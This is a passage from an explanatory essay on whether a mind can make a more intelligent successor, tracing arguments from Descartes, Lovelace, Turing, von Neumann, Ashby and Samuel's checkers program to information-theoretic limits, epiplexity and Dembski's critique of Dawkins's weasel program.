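# Can intelligence increase across successive generations of minds?

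## The question and the old principle that a maker must be greater than what it makes

The question of whether intelligence can increase across successive generations of minds arises in philosophy, biology and computer science. For it to increase, a mind or group of minds must be able to produce a more intelligent one, which must be able to do the same. People usually model this process on biological evolution and on how culture is passed down. Some also use both models to argue that minds made on purpose, especially artificial intelligence (AI), could be more intelligent than the people who make them.

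An old principle holds that nothing can give what it does not have, so a mind of limited intelligence seems unable to make anything more intelligent than itself. Puppets don't breathe and statues don't reproduce, as the writer Kevin Kelly observes in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, and most things people make in their own image are poorer than the original. Yet children often surpass their parents, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic thousands of times better than the engineers who designed it. Defenders of the principle knew that children could surpass their parents and had an explanation for it.

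### Descartes and the argument from design

Descartes gave the principle its classical form in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). He held that nothing can have more reality than what produced it, which the translation used in Lee's *Descartes' Causal Principles* calls its "efficient and total cause". Lee also lists a companion principle, that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality in itself as the idea represents. Descartes used both principles to argue that God exists. He found in himself the idea of an infinite and perfect being. Since he was neither infinite nor perfect, he concluded that the idea had to come from a being that was.

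The degrees of "reality" in this argument are different from degrees of intelligence. In the SparkNotes text of the Third Meditation, Descartes ranks ideas of substances above ideas of modes or accidents, which are roughly the properties of substances, and the idea of God above ideas of finite substances. A dull person and a brilliant one are both finite substances, so they have the same degree of reality. Taken strictly, then, the principle rules out a finite thing causing an infinite one, but not ordinary parents having a clever child.

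The everyday version of the principle is about ability, whereas Descartes's is about reality, though he sometimes leans towards ability himself. In the Fourth Meditation he writes, "The more skilled the craftsman, the more perfect the thing that he makes." Even if more able makers can make more able things, it doesn't follow that no maker can make something more able than itself. If the best thing each maker could make had twice its maker's ability, more able makers could still make more able things, but those things would exceed their makers.

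Descartes held that, insofar as he was a thinking thing, his parents "did not even make me"; they only arranged the matter that he took to contain his mind. A child more gifted than its parents is then no exception to the principle, because the parents did not make the child's mind. But engineers arrange matter too. If a mind better than the arranger's can arise when parents arrange matter, the causal principle gives no reason why one could not arise when engineers do. A Cartesian can add that God joins a mind to a child's body and need not do so for a machine, but that is a separate theological premise.

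The word "total" weakens the everyday version further. A child's total cause includes teachers, books, other children and the physical world as well as the parents. So even if ability could never exceed its total cause, it could still exceed the maker's.

William Paley's argument from design depends on much the same intuition. Paley reasoned from a watch to a watchmaker and from living bodies to God. According to the paper *Teleonomy*, he thought only an intelligent creator could account for the appearance of purpose. An editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of papers by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, gives the premise as the claim that a machine cannot exhibit more design than its designer put in. The premise surely appeals partly because people who make things usually do know what they are making and why. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and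 Skinnerian Selection* quotes the science journalist George Johnson's suggestion that Paley had things backwards, and that the picture of God as a machinist reflects ourselves.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The best-known version of this principle for machines is Ada Lovelace's. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. In Note G, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that "the Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing left out the first "whatever" when he quoted her, and many people know the sentence in that form.

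She meant the remark to guard against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. In the longer extract in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*, she also expects the engine to have an "indirect and reciprocal influence on science itself", because the people who rearranged their formulae to suit it, rather than the engine itself, would see their subjects in a new light.

Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could learn, but added that this did not show that the Analytical Engine could not learn. The Engine was a universal digital computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any machine that works in discrete steps, including one that thinks for itself, if such a machine can exist. Turing answered the complaint that machines do nothing really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did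 not grow out of something they were taught.

He then took up the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines surprised him all the time, he wrote, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry and made mistakes. He did not expect this to convince anyone, and it shouldn't, because a surprise caused by the maker's carelessness doesn't show that the machine is superior. His explanation of where the complaint goes wrong is much stronger. He thought it relied on an assumption, common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. The assumption is false, so working out consequences can yield something that the person who supplied the premises did not have.

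Lovelace's sentence is still true if read literally, since the engine does only what we know how to order it to do. But it doesn't follow that the engine can do no better than we can, because we can order a search without knowing what it will find. A programmer who is a middling chess player can tell a machine how to generate moves and compare positions, and the machine can follow those orders exactly and still find moves the programmer would have missed.

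### Darwin and "absolute ignorance"

Turing's programmer at least knows the procedure, but in Darwin's theory nobody does. Organisms vary, some variations help in the struggle for life, and offspring inherit them. In this process, called variation and selection, many different candidates appear and those that pass a test are kept. Nobody needs to know beforehand which will pass.

Robert Mackenzie Beverley, a Yorkshire magistrate and controversialist, understood this consequence of Darwin's theory and thought it absurd. He summarized the theory scornfully, in capitals, as the claim that to make "a perfect and beautiful machine", "it is not requisite to know how to ...". It seemed to him that Darwin, by "a strange inversion of reasoning", thought "Absolute Ignorance fully qualified to take the place of Absolute Wisdom". The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the passage famous. His *Darwin's "Strange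 Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) credits it to "MacKenzie 1868", but the library record for Beverley's *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species* gives the date as 1867.

Dennett agrees with the description but does not share its scorn. He says that before Darwin, people held a "trickle-down" theory of creation, in which every made thing comes from something more exalted, and that Darwin replaced it with a "bubble-up" theory. He credits Turing with a second inversion. Computers were once people who calculated for a living, often with degrees in mathematics, and Turing showed that a device could do their work perfectly without understanding what arithmetic is. In a later note, *Comment on Schliesser*, Dennett (2018) calls the two inversions sibling species.

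If Darwin is right, the general principle is false, since natural selection produced human minds without any intelligence. But natural selection is not a mind, so this does not settle whether a mind must be greater than the minds it makes. It does show that a maker need not understand what it makes. Natural selection took billions of years, and how much faster a maker with some understanding could work remains an open question.

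### Terms

Intelligence here means the ability to solve a wide range of problems, judged by performance and not by whether the solver understands what it is doing. A generation is one step in a line of minds in which a later mind gets its abilities partly from an earlier one, whether by birth, teaching, design or training. A created successor is a mind that earlier minds made on purpose, by design or training, which excludes children, even planned ones.

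Turing traced an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that nobody would call education. Birth and education correspond to two of the channels by which one generation can pass abilities to the next:

- Genes. Parents pass them on without choosing or understanding them.
- Teaching and imitation. Dennett describes culture as a second information highway beside the genes. It brings people valuable information of which their parents had no inkling, and language lets a recipe travel through a chain of people who don't really understand it.
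- Design or training. The maker sets the structure of the new mind directly, or chooses the examples and rewards that shape it. Turing's proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it combines this channel with teaching.

Turing's "other experience" is what a mind learns from the world by itself, rather than from another mind. It is one obvious way for a successor to gain something its maker never had.

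Something can exceed its maker in several ways. A calculator is faster than its designers at steps they could carry out themselves. An encyclopaedia stores more knowledge than its authors have but cannot solve problems, even though Turing put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at about 2 × 10⁹ binary digits, twice what he thought a machine would need to do well in his imitation game, in which it must pass for a person in conversation. A chess program can be better than its programmers at one skill. Only general ability, across many kinds of problem, is intelligence in the sense above, although enough speed or knowledge can raise that ability by making more problems solvable.

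The answer also depends on whether one compares a generation's average or its best members. The average can rise while the best stay where they were, as happens when schooling reaches children who used to go without. In *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby considers the best and concludes that human intellectual powers are bounded, because tests find few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. This evidence is weaker than it looks because IQ tests score people by their place in the population. On the usual modern scale (average 100, standard deviation 15), a normal distribution puts fewer than one person in ten billion above 200, so tests would find nobody there whatever the limits of the brain.

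Groups raise a similar difficulty. The maker of a modern machine is usually a team that draws on centuries of other people's work. A machine might outperform every member of the team individually and still do worse than the team working together, so it is a mistake to treat the two comparisons as equivalent.

### Three claims

People who say that intelligence can grow across generations may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. In the notation used above for the craftsman:

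- *Possibility*: a successor can exceed its maker once, so f(x) is greater than x for at least some makers. Example: average chess players write a program that beats them.
- *Repetition*: this can happen again and again, so that x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on keep rising. Example: an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still.
- *Sustained or accelerating growth*: the gains do not shrink. Example: each system in that line improves on its maker by at least as much as its maker improved on the one before.

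Each mind could make a more intelligent one forever without sustained growth, because the gains could keep shrinking. Suppose a mind that scores 100 makes one that scores 110, which makes one that scores 115, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every mind scores higher than its maker, but none reaches 120. The statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" therefore requires more than each mind surpassing its maker.

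Whether growth is sustained also depends on how it is measured. If three successive systems answer 84, 92 and 96 per cent of a test correctly, the gain shrinks from eight percentage points to four, but the share of wrong answers halves each time. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down means little without a stated unit of measurement.

The Technium essay helps distinguish making one smarter mind from doing so repeatedly. Kelly thinks a mind may need to pass some threshold before it can make a better one: a frog's mind cannot, and a chimpanzee's probably cannot. Below the threshold, a mind of intelligence x can make only a lesser mind, so f(x) is less than x. People assume that human minds are above it, and some also assume that successive generations could then reach every possible mind. Kelly calls this second assumption an act of faith. His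 examples are dated, ending with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. His logical point still holds, because neither one success nor a billion years of success by another route shows where a line of created successors would stop.

No single kind of evidence covers all of this well.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal theory | Whether possibility or repetition involves a contradiction, and what growth would require | A proof cannot show that real minds meet its assumptions |
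| Fossils and genomes | Repetition over very many generations with no designer | Skulls preserve brain size, not performance |
| Breeding experiments | Whether selection keeps raising a trait, and when the gains level off | The breeder is a far more capable mind than the animals |
| Transmission chains, in which each person learns a task from the one before and passes it on | Whether skills come to exceed what one person could invent | Short chains and simple tasks |
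| Historical records of test scores and technology | Whether whole populations come to perform better, and how fast | Schooling, health and tools all change together |
| Experiments with artificial learners | All three claims, with a measurement at every generation | Mostly narrow tasks with a clear score |
| Present AI systems | Possibility, for created successors directly | People still take part in making each new system |

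## How a maker can be outdone: von Neumann, Turing and Ashby

Between 1948 and 1956, three people worked out how a machine might build something better than itself or become better than its maker. The mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another more complicated than itself. Turing asked how to produce a machine that learns. Ashby, a psychiatrist and cyberneticist, asked whether a machine could play better chess than the person who designed it.

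### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann started from the observation that machine tools normally make things simpler than themselves. To build something, a machine seems to need both a complete plan of the product and the equipment to carry it out, so complexity should fall with each generation. But organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over geological time some lines have become much more complicated. *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (McMullin, 2000) reconstructs von Neumann's solution in a compact notation.

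Von Neumann imagined a general constructor that could build any machine made from a stock of standard parts. It would read a description of the machine from a tape, collect the parts and assemble them. Just as a universal computer can carry out any computation when given the right program, the constructor could build machines far more complicated than itself, provided that somebody supplied the tape.

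Suppose somebody gives u its own description, d(u). It builds another u, but the new one has no tape and can't build anything. Writing the tape into the description doesn't help, because the description would then have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the tape twice. The constructor first decodes the tape to build the machine. Then it copies the tape symbol by symbol, without decoding it, and attaches the copy to what it has built. With the copying equipment counted as part of u, and an arrow for "produces", this gives:

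(u + d(m)) → (m + d(m))

If m is u itself, the machine reproduces: (u + d(u)) → (u + d(u)). Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying it for their descendants and decoding it to make proteins.

So far the offspring only equals its parent. But the constructor can also carry extra machinery m that plays no part in reproduction, and the combination reproduces just as well:

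((u + m) + d(u + m)) → ((u + m) + d(u + m))

Suppose that an accident alters a few symbols in the part of the tape that describes m, so that the tape describes different machinery, m′. The parent's own body does not change, but its next offspring has both m′ and a tape that describes m′, so all later generations inherit the change. An accidental change to a machine's body, by contrast, disappears with that machine. An accident to the part of the tape that describes u usually produces offspring that cannot reproduce.

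Since u can decode any description, m can be anything from nothing to machinery of any complexity, and changes to the tape lead from one m to another. Simple machines can therefore have more and more complicated descendants, although no machine along the way plans an improvement. McMullin thinks this was von Neumann's real achievement, more than self-reproduction itself. It disproves the claim that machines can only make things simpler than themselves.

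A parent with the tape for m′ contains everything in m′, but it did not before the accident, which came from outside the parent. Similarly, the child's "total cause" includes much more than its parents.

The existence of such paths doesn't mean that any population will follow them. Offspring with more machinery need more parts and take longer to build, so simpler rivals will outbreed them unless the machinery is useful. A collision with a neighbour can also wreck a machine in von Neumann's detailed design. Complexity isn't the same as intelligence either. Von Neumann used the word to mean the difficulty of what an object can do, which is close to intelligence, but he never made the idea precise, and his construction works equally well when m is useless. He removed an objection to repeated increases in complexity but gave no reason to expect them. Such a reason would have to include something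 that selects the better machinery.

### Turing's child machine

In Turing's proposal, the experimenter does the selecting. Turing wanted a learning machine because writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write the 10⁹ digits he thought the imitation game required, even if they threw nothing away. It seemed quicker to write a small program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

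Turing didn't expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. An experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this with evolution. The design of the child machine corresponds to heredity, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

Turing expected experimenting with child machines to go faster than evolution. Survival is a slow way of measuring an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can notice one sooner. An experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can also often think of a change that will fix it, instead of relying on random changes. Turing had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

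Survival doesn't depend on the maker's opinion, so replacing natural selection with the experimenter's judgement changes the test as well as the speed. The pupil can still surpass the teacher, because people can recognise many things they could not have produced. A weak chess player can see that a position is checkmate without being able to find the moves that lead there, and checking a proof is usually easier than discovering it. But an experimenter who can't tell a better answer from a worse one can't select for better answers, and a good pupil will learn to produce confident nonsense if the teacher regularly mistakes it for insight.

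### Can a chess machine outplay its designer?

Chess offers a fairly objective test of whether a machine can outdo its maker. *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (Scientific American, 1950) suggested that a chess machine might defeat the designer of its program. Ashby's *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952) extended the question to makers in general. He discussed it the same year at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York where engineers, biologists and social scientists developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

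Ashby ruled out a win that came from calculating further ahead than the designer, because the machine would only be doing faster what the designer told it to do. If the designer could see three moves ahead, Ashby wanted to restrict the machine to three as well. It would then have to win by judging positions better than the designer could have programmed it to.

Ashby compared the designer with a father who plays chess badly. His son can still become a good player, because he can learn from his own games as well as from his father. The machine must also be able to learn from its own games. If the programmer only lists all the good moves, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* points out, the computer can be no better than its designer. Ashby therefore wanted the machine to get its variations from a random source, which would sooner or later produce moves that the designer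 could not conceive. Feedback from wins and losses would determine which variations it kept.

Two engineers at the conference objected. Julian Bigelow, who had worked with von Neumann and with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, said that randomness adds no information. Jerome Wiesner said that a systematic search would do just as well.

Bigelow was right about the random source, since noise contains no information about which chess moves are good. Ashby later made the same point in *What is an intelligent machine?*, which holds that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. The chess machine gets this information from the results of games. These results depend on the rules of chess and the opponent's replies, and the designer need not know them in advance. Without these results, Bigelow's objection would be decisive, because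 the machine would have many new moves and no way to tell which to keep.

Wiesner was right too. If exactly one candidate in a hundred is good, going through them in order takes about 50 trials on average to find it, while drawing at random, with repeats, takes 100. Turing had discussed the same choice in 1950, using the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The answer is 81, and counting up from 51 reaches it on the thirty-first try. Turing still thought the random method was probably better for a learning machine. A systematic search may have to get through a huge block with no solutions first, and it requires keeping track of what has been tried, which is impossible in evolution.

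Ashby's conclusion holds despite Wiesner's objection, because a designer who orders a systematic search doesn't know which candidate will pass either. One of Ashby's machines, the Homeostat, shows how little the distinction between random and systematic search matters. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* describes it as four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles did not stay at the centre, the machine changed its internal settings until they did. Ashby had used a table of random numbers to provide about 300,000 combinations of settings. Once printed, such a table is a fixed list, so working through it is a systematic search.

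Conant (1981) reprinted the chess article in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*. In his introduction to it, he says that a machine that can use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in, because its true designer is the explicit designer together with the environment. This states the result fairly and fits the weaker version of the old principle, which holds that ability cannot exceed its total cause.

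### Intelligence as selection

In 1956 Ashby widened the argument from chess to problems in general. "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which opens *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, treats solving a problem as selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. Ashby's example is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which takes 73 binary digits to write in a simple code. If each air molecule's turn to the left or right at a collision is read as a binary digit, the molecules in one cubic centimetre produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child may doodle it too, but is just as likely to doodle that the sum is 2. As the child learns mathematics, it writes fewer equations and more of them are right. Ashby thought geniuses were remarkable for how well they discard wrong answers, not for how much they produce.

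If intelligence is selection, a maker can be outdone when a small selection sets off a larger one. In Ashby's example, a man chooses between the only two plumbers he knows, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener who picks a sieve doesn't have to pick out each stone, because the sieve separates them.

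Amplification in these examples depends on a source of selection that already exists. The secretary can do so well because someone compiled the directory, and the sieve works because stones are bigger than grains of soil. The maker's small choice gives access to that source, much as a stoker's shovelling releases the energy of the coal, to use another of Ashby's comparisons. Where no such source exists, choosing a selector does not help the maker.

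To have a machine solve social problems, Ashby proposed specifying the result and leaving the search to the machine. The specification might be fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine would keep disturbing the economy, or a model of it, until these conditions held. Ashby proved that if such a system settles into a permanent state, that state meets the conditions, but his theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will ever settle.

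Ashby knew that time was the serious difficulty, and he devoted half the article to it. Suppose a solution has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. Testing every combination would take far longer than the age of the universe, even at a million combinations every microsecond. But if one can test each component separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and at one a second they take a little over a day. Problems in which similar solutions have similar merit are also easier, because one can learn something about similar solutions from each trial.

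His own chess illustration exaggerates the difficulty. He supposed that each side had ten men with six moves each, and concluded that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would take nearly a billion billion years to search two moves by each player. That figure comes from letting all ten men move at every turn. In chess a player moves one man at a time, which gives about 60 options at each of four turns, or some 13 million sequences, which the machine could search in 13 seconds.

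How this applies to making minds depends on how far a mind divides into parts that one can improve separately, and Ashby had no evidence about that. He argued that social and economic systems often divide this way, at least temporarily, but in his summary he claimed only that it is "not impossible" that the method may succeed on social and economic problems.

### How good the test has to be

Turing and Ashby both rely on a test to pick out the better candidates. Suppose a designer varies a chess program at random, and one in every 100 variations is better than the best program the designer can write. The chance that 500 variations include no better program is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance that they include at least one is about 99.3 per cent. The designer will very probably produce a better program this way, but needs the test to find it.

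The designer still has to find the better ones. Suppose the test passes every program that is better, but also passes 5 per cent of the inferior ones. Out of 500 programs, about 5 are better, and all of them pass. About 495 are inferior, and about 25 of those pass. So only 5 of the 30 or so programs that pass are better, or about 17 per cent. A designer who picks one of them at random will probably end up with a worse program than before.

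More candidates don't help. With 5,000 variations there would be about 50 better programs and nearly 250 false passes, and the proportion would still be 17 per cent. Only a more accurate test raises it, and the accuracy required goes up as improvements become rarer:

| Inferior programs that pass by mistake | Share of passes that are really better, if 1 candidate in 100 is better | The same, if 1 in 10,000 is better |
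|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

The right-hand column matters when the process is repeated, because better programs are likely to be harder to find after several rounds of improvement. If only one candidate in 10,000 is better than the current best, the designer needs 50,000 variations, instead of 500, to have the same 99.3 per cent chance of producing a better one. A test that was good enough in the first round would then be almost useless, so the designer has to improve the test as well as the candidates for the gains to continue.

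If an inferior program passes because it was lucky in one game, the designer can simply make it play again. Two independent tests that each wrongly pass 5 per cent of inferior programs will together pass only 0.25 per cent of them, and about 80 per cent of the programs that pass both are then better. But repetition only corrects for luck. If the test is the designer's own opinion and the designer overrates reckless attacks, the same bad programs will pass every time. An external test has the practical advantage of not depending on the designer's opinion, although it can have systematic faults too. If the opponent has one peculiar weakness, programs that can do nothing except exploit it will keep passing.

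### Samuel's checkers program

Within a few years, a working program provided a test of this reasoning. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had been programming computers to learn checkers (draughts). He reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

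The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. In the version that learned to generalise, Samuel listed 38 features that might matter and left the program to find out which did, how much, and in which direction. It used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. When a feature repeatedly proved of little use, the program replaced it with one from the reserve.

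During self-play, the program acted as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for the whole game. A neutral part of the program then decided which had done better. If Alpha had, Beta took over its scoring system. Once Alpha had failed enough times, usually three, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero. Samuel included this drastic step because a program that improves only in small steps can get stuck with weights that any small change would make worse, even though a quite different set would be better.

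Alpha also needed a way to evaluate its weights during a game. Samuel saw a logical difficulty here, because the program's only measure of a position was the scoring system it was meant to improve. He had the program compare a position's score with the score it got by looking several moves ahead. Even a crude scoring system is more reliable a few moves later, when an exchange of pieces has shown who gained. If the two scores differed, the program adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to the second. A crude scoring system could therefore help train a better one, because looking ahead brought in facts about the game that the original score had missed.

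Samuel himself set a fixed value on having more pieces than the opponent, because this defined the program's goal. He noted that if he had reversed the sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and learned to lose its pieces better and better. He would also have liked the program to invent its own features, but he found no satisfactory way to make it do so.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used programs like this as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He thought the programs showed originality in their tactics and even in the weights they settled on. He also noticed that they played the endgame clumsily because they used the same strategy throughout.

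Wiener reports in *God and Golem, Inc.* that after a day or so of learning, Samuel's checkers program beat its maker rather consistently for a considerable time. Samuel said he had been no expert to begin with, and after more instruction and practice he could beat the program again. Wiener thought the program's victories still counted, and they do, because Samuel should have had no difficulty defeating it if he had foreseen all its new habits. The program played checkers better than Samuel did at the time, which supports the possibility that a machine can exceed its maker at a single skill but isn't evidence about general intelligence.

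It is harder to say whether Samuel's program outplayed him in Ashby's sense. Ashby wanted the machine to see no further ahead than its designer. Samuel's program always looked at least three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and followed some sequences of captures for up to twenty, so some of its advantage may have come from calculation alone. The learning certainly contributed, since Alpha displaced Beta only by doing better in a game, but Samuel's matches against the program don't show how much of the advantage came from each.

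Samuel rejected Wiener's larger conclusion. Four months after Wiener's article appeared in *Science*, Samuel wrote in the same journal that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. The passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, is mainly about intentions. Samuel held that whatever a machine seems to intend comes from its programmer, and his own program supports this, since he had fixed its goal. As a statement about ability, however, the sentence conflicts with his own report, where he described the correct signs and weights of the features as "unknown and unspecified" when learning began. He can't have put in weights he didn't know, and the program got them from games.

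Wiener thought this kind of learning would work wherever there was an objective standard of success. In checkers, for example, a player may be very unsure how to win but can always tell whether he has won. Wiener's counterexample was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn a successful policy there because the game has no objective standard of success.

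Even with a clear standard, progress in checkers was slow. The program could choose only from features Samuel had thought of, and he still had to add any better ones himself. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) described a new way of combining features and a much deeper search. The program played far better than before but still couldn't outplay the masters.

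## Proofs and principles said to rule it out

Information theory and logic have exact counterparts to Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in. People have used them to argue that no mind can make a more intelligent one. Most of the mathematics is sound, but people dispute whether it measures intelligence and whether real makers meet its assumptions.

### Information cannot come from nowhere

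The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string of symbols x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results will print them.

Suppose a program f turns an input x into an output f(x). Anyone can print that output by joining the shortest program for x to f, so

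K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. If the maker is a program and the successor is its output, the successor can hardly be more complex than the maker and the maker's input together.

The same limit holds over many generations. Suppose each machine makes the next, with no outside input. A program can print the millionth machine's code by running the first machine and stopping at the right generation. Besides the first machine's code and a fixed amount of extra code, the program needs only the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write.

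But complexity isn't the same as ability. The results of a million coin tosses are about as complex as a string of that length can be, yet they solve no problems. A program that plays perfect chess can be simple, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to follow every line of play to the end and choose the best move. It would take far too long to run, but it is shorter than many programs that play well in practice. If each machine in a series searched one move deeper than the last, each generation would generally play better chess while gaining almost no complexity. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a mind producing a more intelligent one, or this happening repeatedly.

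The data-processing inequality is about knowledge of something in particular. The mutual information between two things, I(X; W), is the number of bits that knowing one saves when describing the other. If W is a source, X is data collected from it, and someone computes Y from X alone, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Suppose W is a disease and X is a hospital's records of it. A successor that learns only from those records can't have more information about the disease than they contain, however cleverly its maker trains it. If nothing in the records depends on the patients' ages, the successor can't learn from them how age affects the disease.

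The inequality does limit a line of minds that never observes the world, and it is one reason to worry about model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they learn from the output of earlier models. But the hospital's doctors have probably not noticed everything in their own records, so a successor can learn more than they did from the same records without violating the inequality. It can also examine new patients.

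### What a mind with limited time can learn

A proof in arithmetic uses no new data and derives only what the axioms already imply, so by either measure it adds essentially no information. Yet people learn from proofs because, as Turing pointed out, nobody sees every consequence of a fact at once. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that the puzzle arises because both theories assume that the observer has unlimited computing power. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned superhuman chess from the rules without any human games. Given the rules and the learning procedure, an observer with unlimited computing power could immediately deduce everything AlphaZero learned, while any other observer would need thousands of hours of computation.

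Their measure, epiplexity, counts only the structure that an observer can learn within a time limit. Among all the programs P that run within the limit, take the one with the smallest value of

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the program's predictions. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that minimizes the sum. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable. Noise has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a short one that treats every outcome as equally likely. A repeating pattern also has little, because a short program predicts all of it.

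Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, using rows of 64 cells that are each on or off. At each step, one of 256 possible rules sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied a rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15 the models soon predicted it perfectly, and under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally simple and the researchers applied each the same number of times, so similar computations can produce something worth learning, only repetition, or only noise.

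A learner can acquire methods that the process behind its data never used. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. To test this, Finzi and colleagues wrote a program that drew sequences of 512 symbols from a table giving the chance that each of eight symbols would follow another. They gave a model the sequence but only part of the table. To predict well, the model had to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence, and its final score matched what a predictor doing both could achieve. The program that produced the data never had to estimate anything, because it could look up every chance in its table. This counts against the common view that a model trained on human writing can at best equal the people who wrote it, although estimating a few missing numbers falls far short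 of outperforming people.

The order of the material matters too. The same researchers trained some models on records of chess games that gave the moves and then the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the models given the position first learned more structure. With further training, they did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A teacher can therefore help a pupil learn more by rearranging what is already known, even though by Shannon's measure the total information is the same in either order.

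When the researchers hid some of rule 30's starting cells, the computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model had to try every possibility. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. The structure depends on the learner's limits, too. With enough computing power, a model that worked through the intermediate rows of rule 54 apparently found the simple rule, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) similarly cautions that simulators can teach a learner that doesn't know their code, but that the epiplexity can collapse once the learner has the code.

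A maker who knew the rules and had unlimited time to work out their consequences would learn nothing from a successor, but no real maker is in that position. The information arguments don't rule out a mind making a more intelligent successor, or that successor doing the same. They also don't settle whether this growth can be sustained, because each further improvement may need much more computation or new observations.

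### Dembski, Dawkins and the weasel

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher in the intelligent design movement, applies a similar principle to selection. He argues that selection cannot create information, only pass on what somebody built into the search. He calls this the conservation of information. His best-known target is a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986).

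Dawkins wanted to show how much faster a search becomes when selection builds on earlier successes. The target was a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. Someone trying a million random strings a second would need nearly 4 × 10²⁶ years on average to hit the right one. Dawkins's program made copies of a random string with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and then repeated the process with that copy. In the first run he reported, it reached the line in 43 generations.

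Dembski objects that the program contained the answer from the start, and he is right. Dawkins himself warned that the example misleads in this respect, because evolution has no distant target. The program is not an example of a successor exceeding its maker, since Dawkins knew the line before the program found it. It does show the value of partial success. If one could check each character separately, 28 × 27 = 756 tries would always be enough, which is Ashby's point about problems that divide into parts.

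A program doesn't have to contain the answer, though. Samuel's checkers program, for example, had to find its own weights. Dembski would say that the information was in the test instead, because the results of games steered the program towards good weights. He supports the general form of this claim with the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

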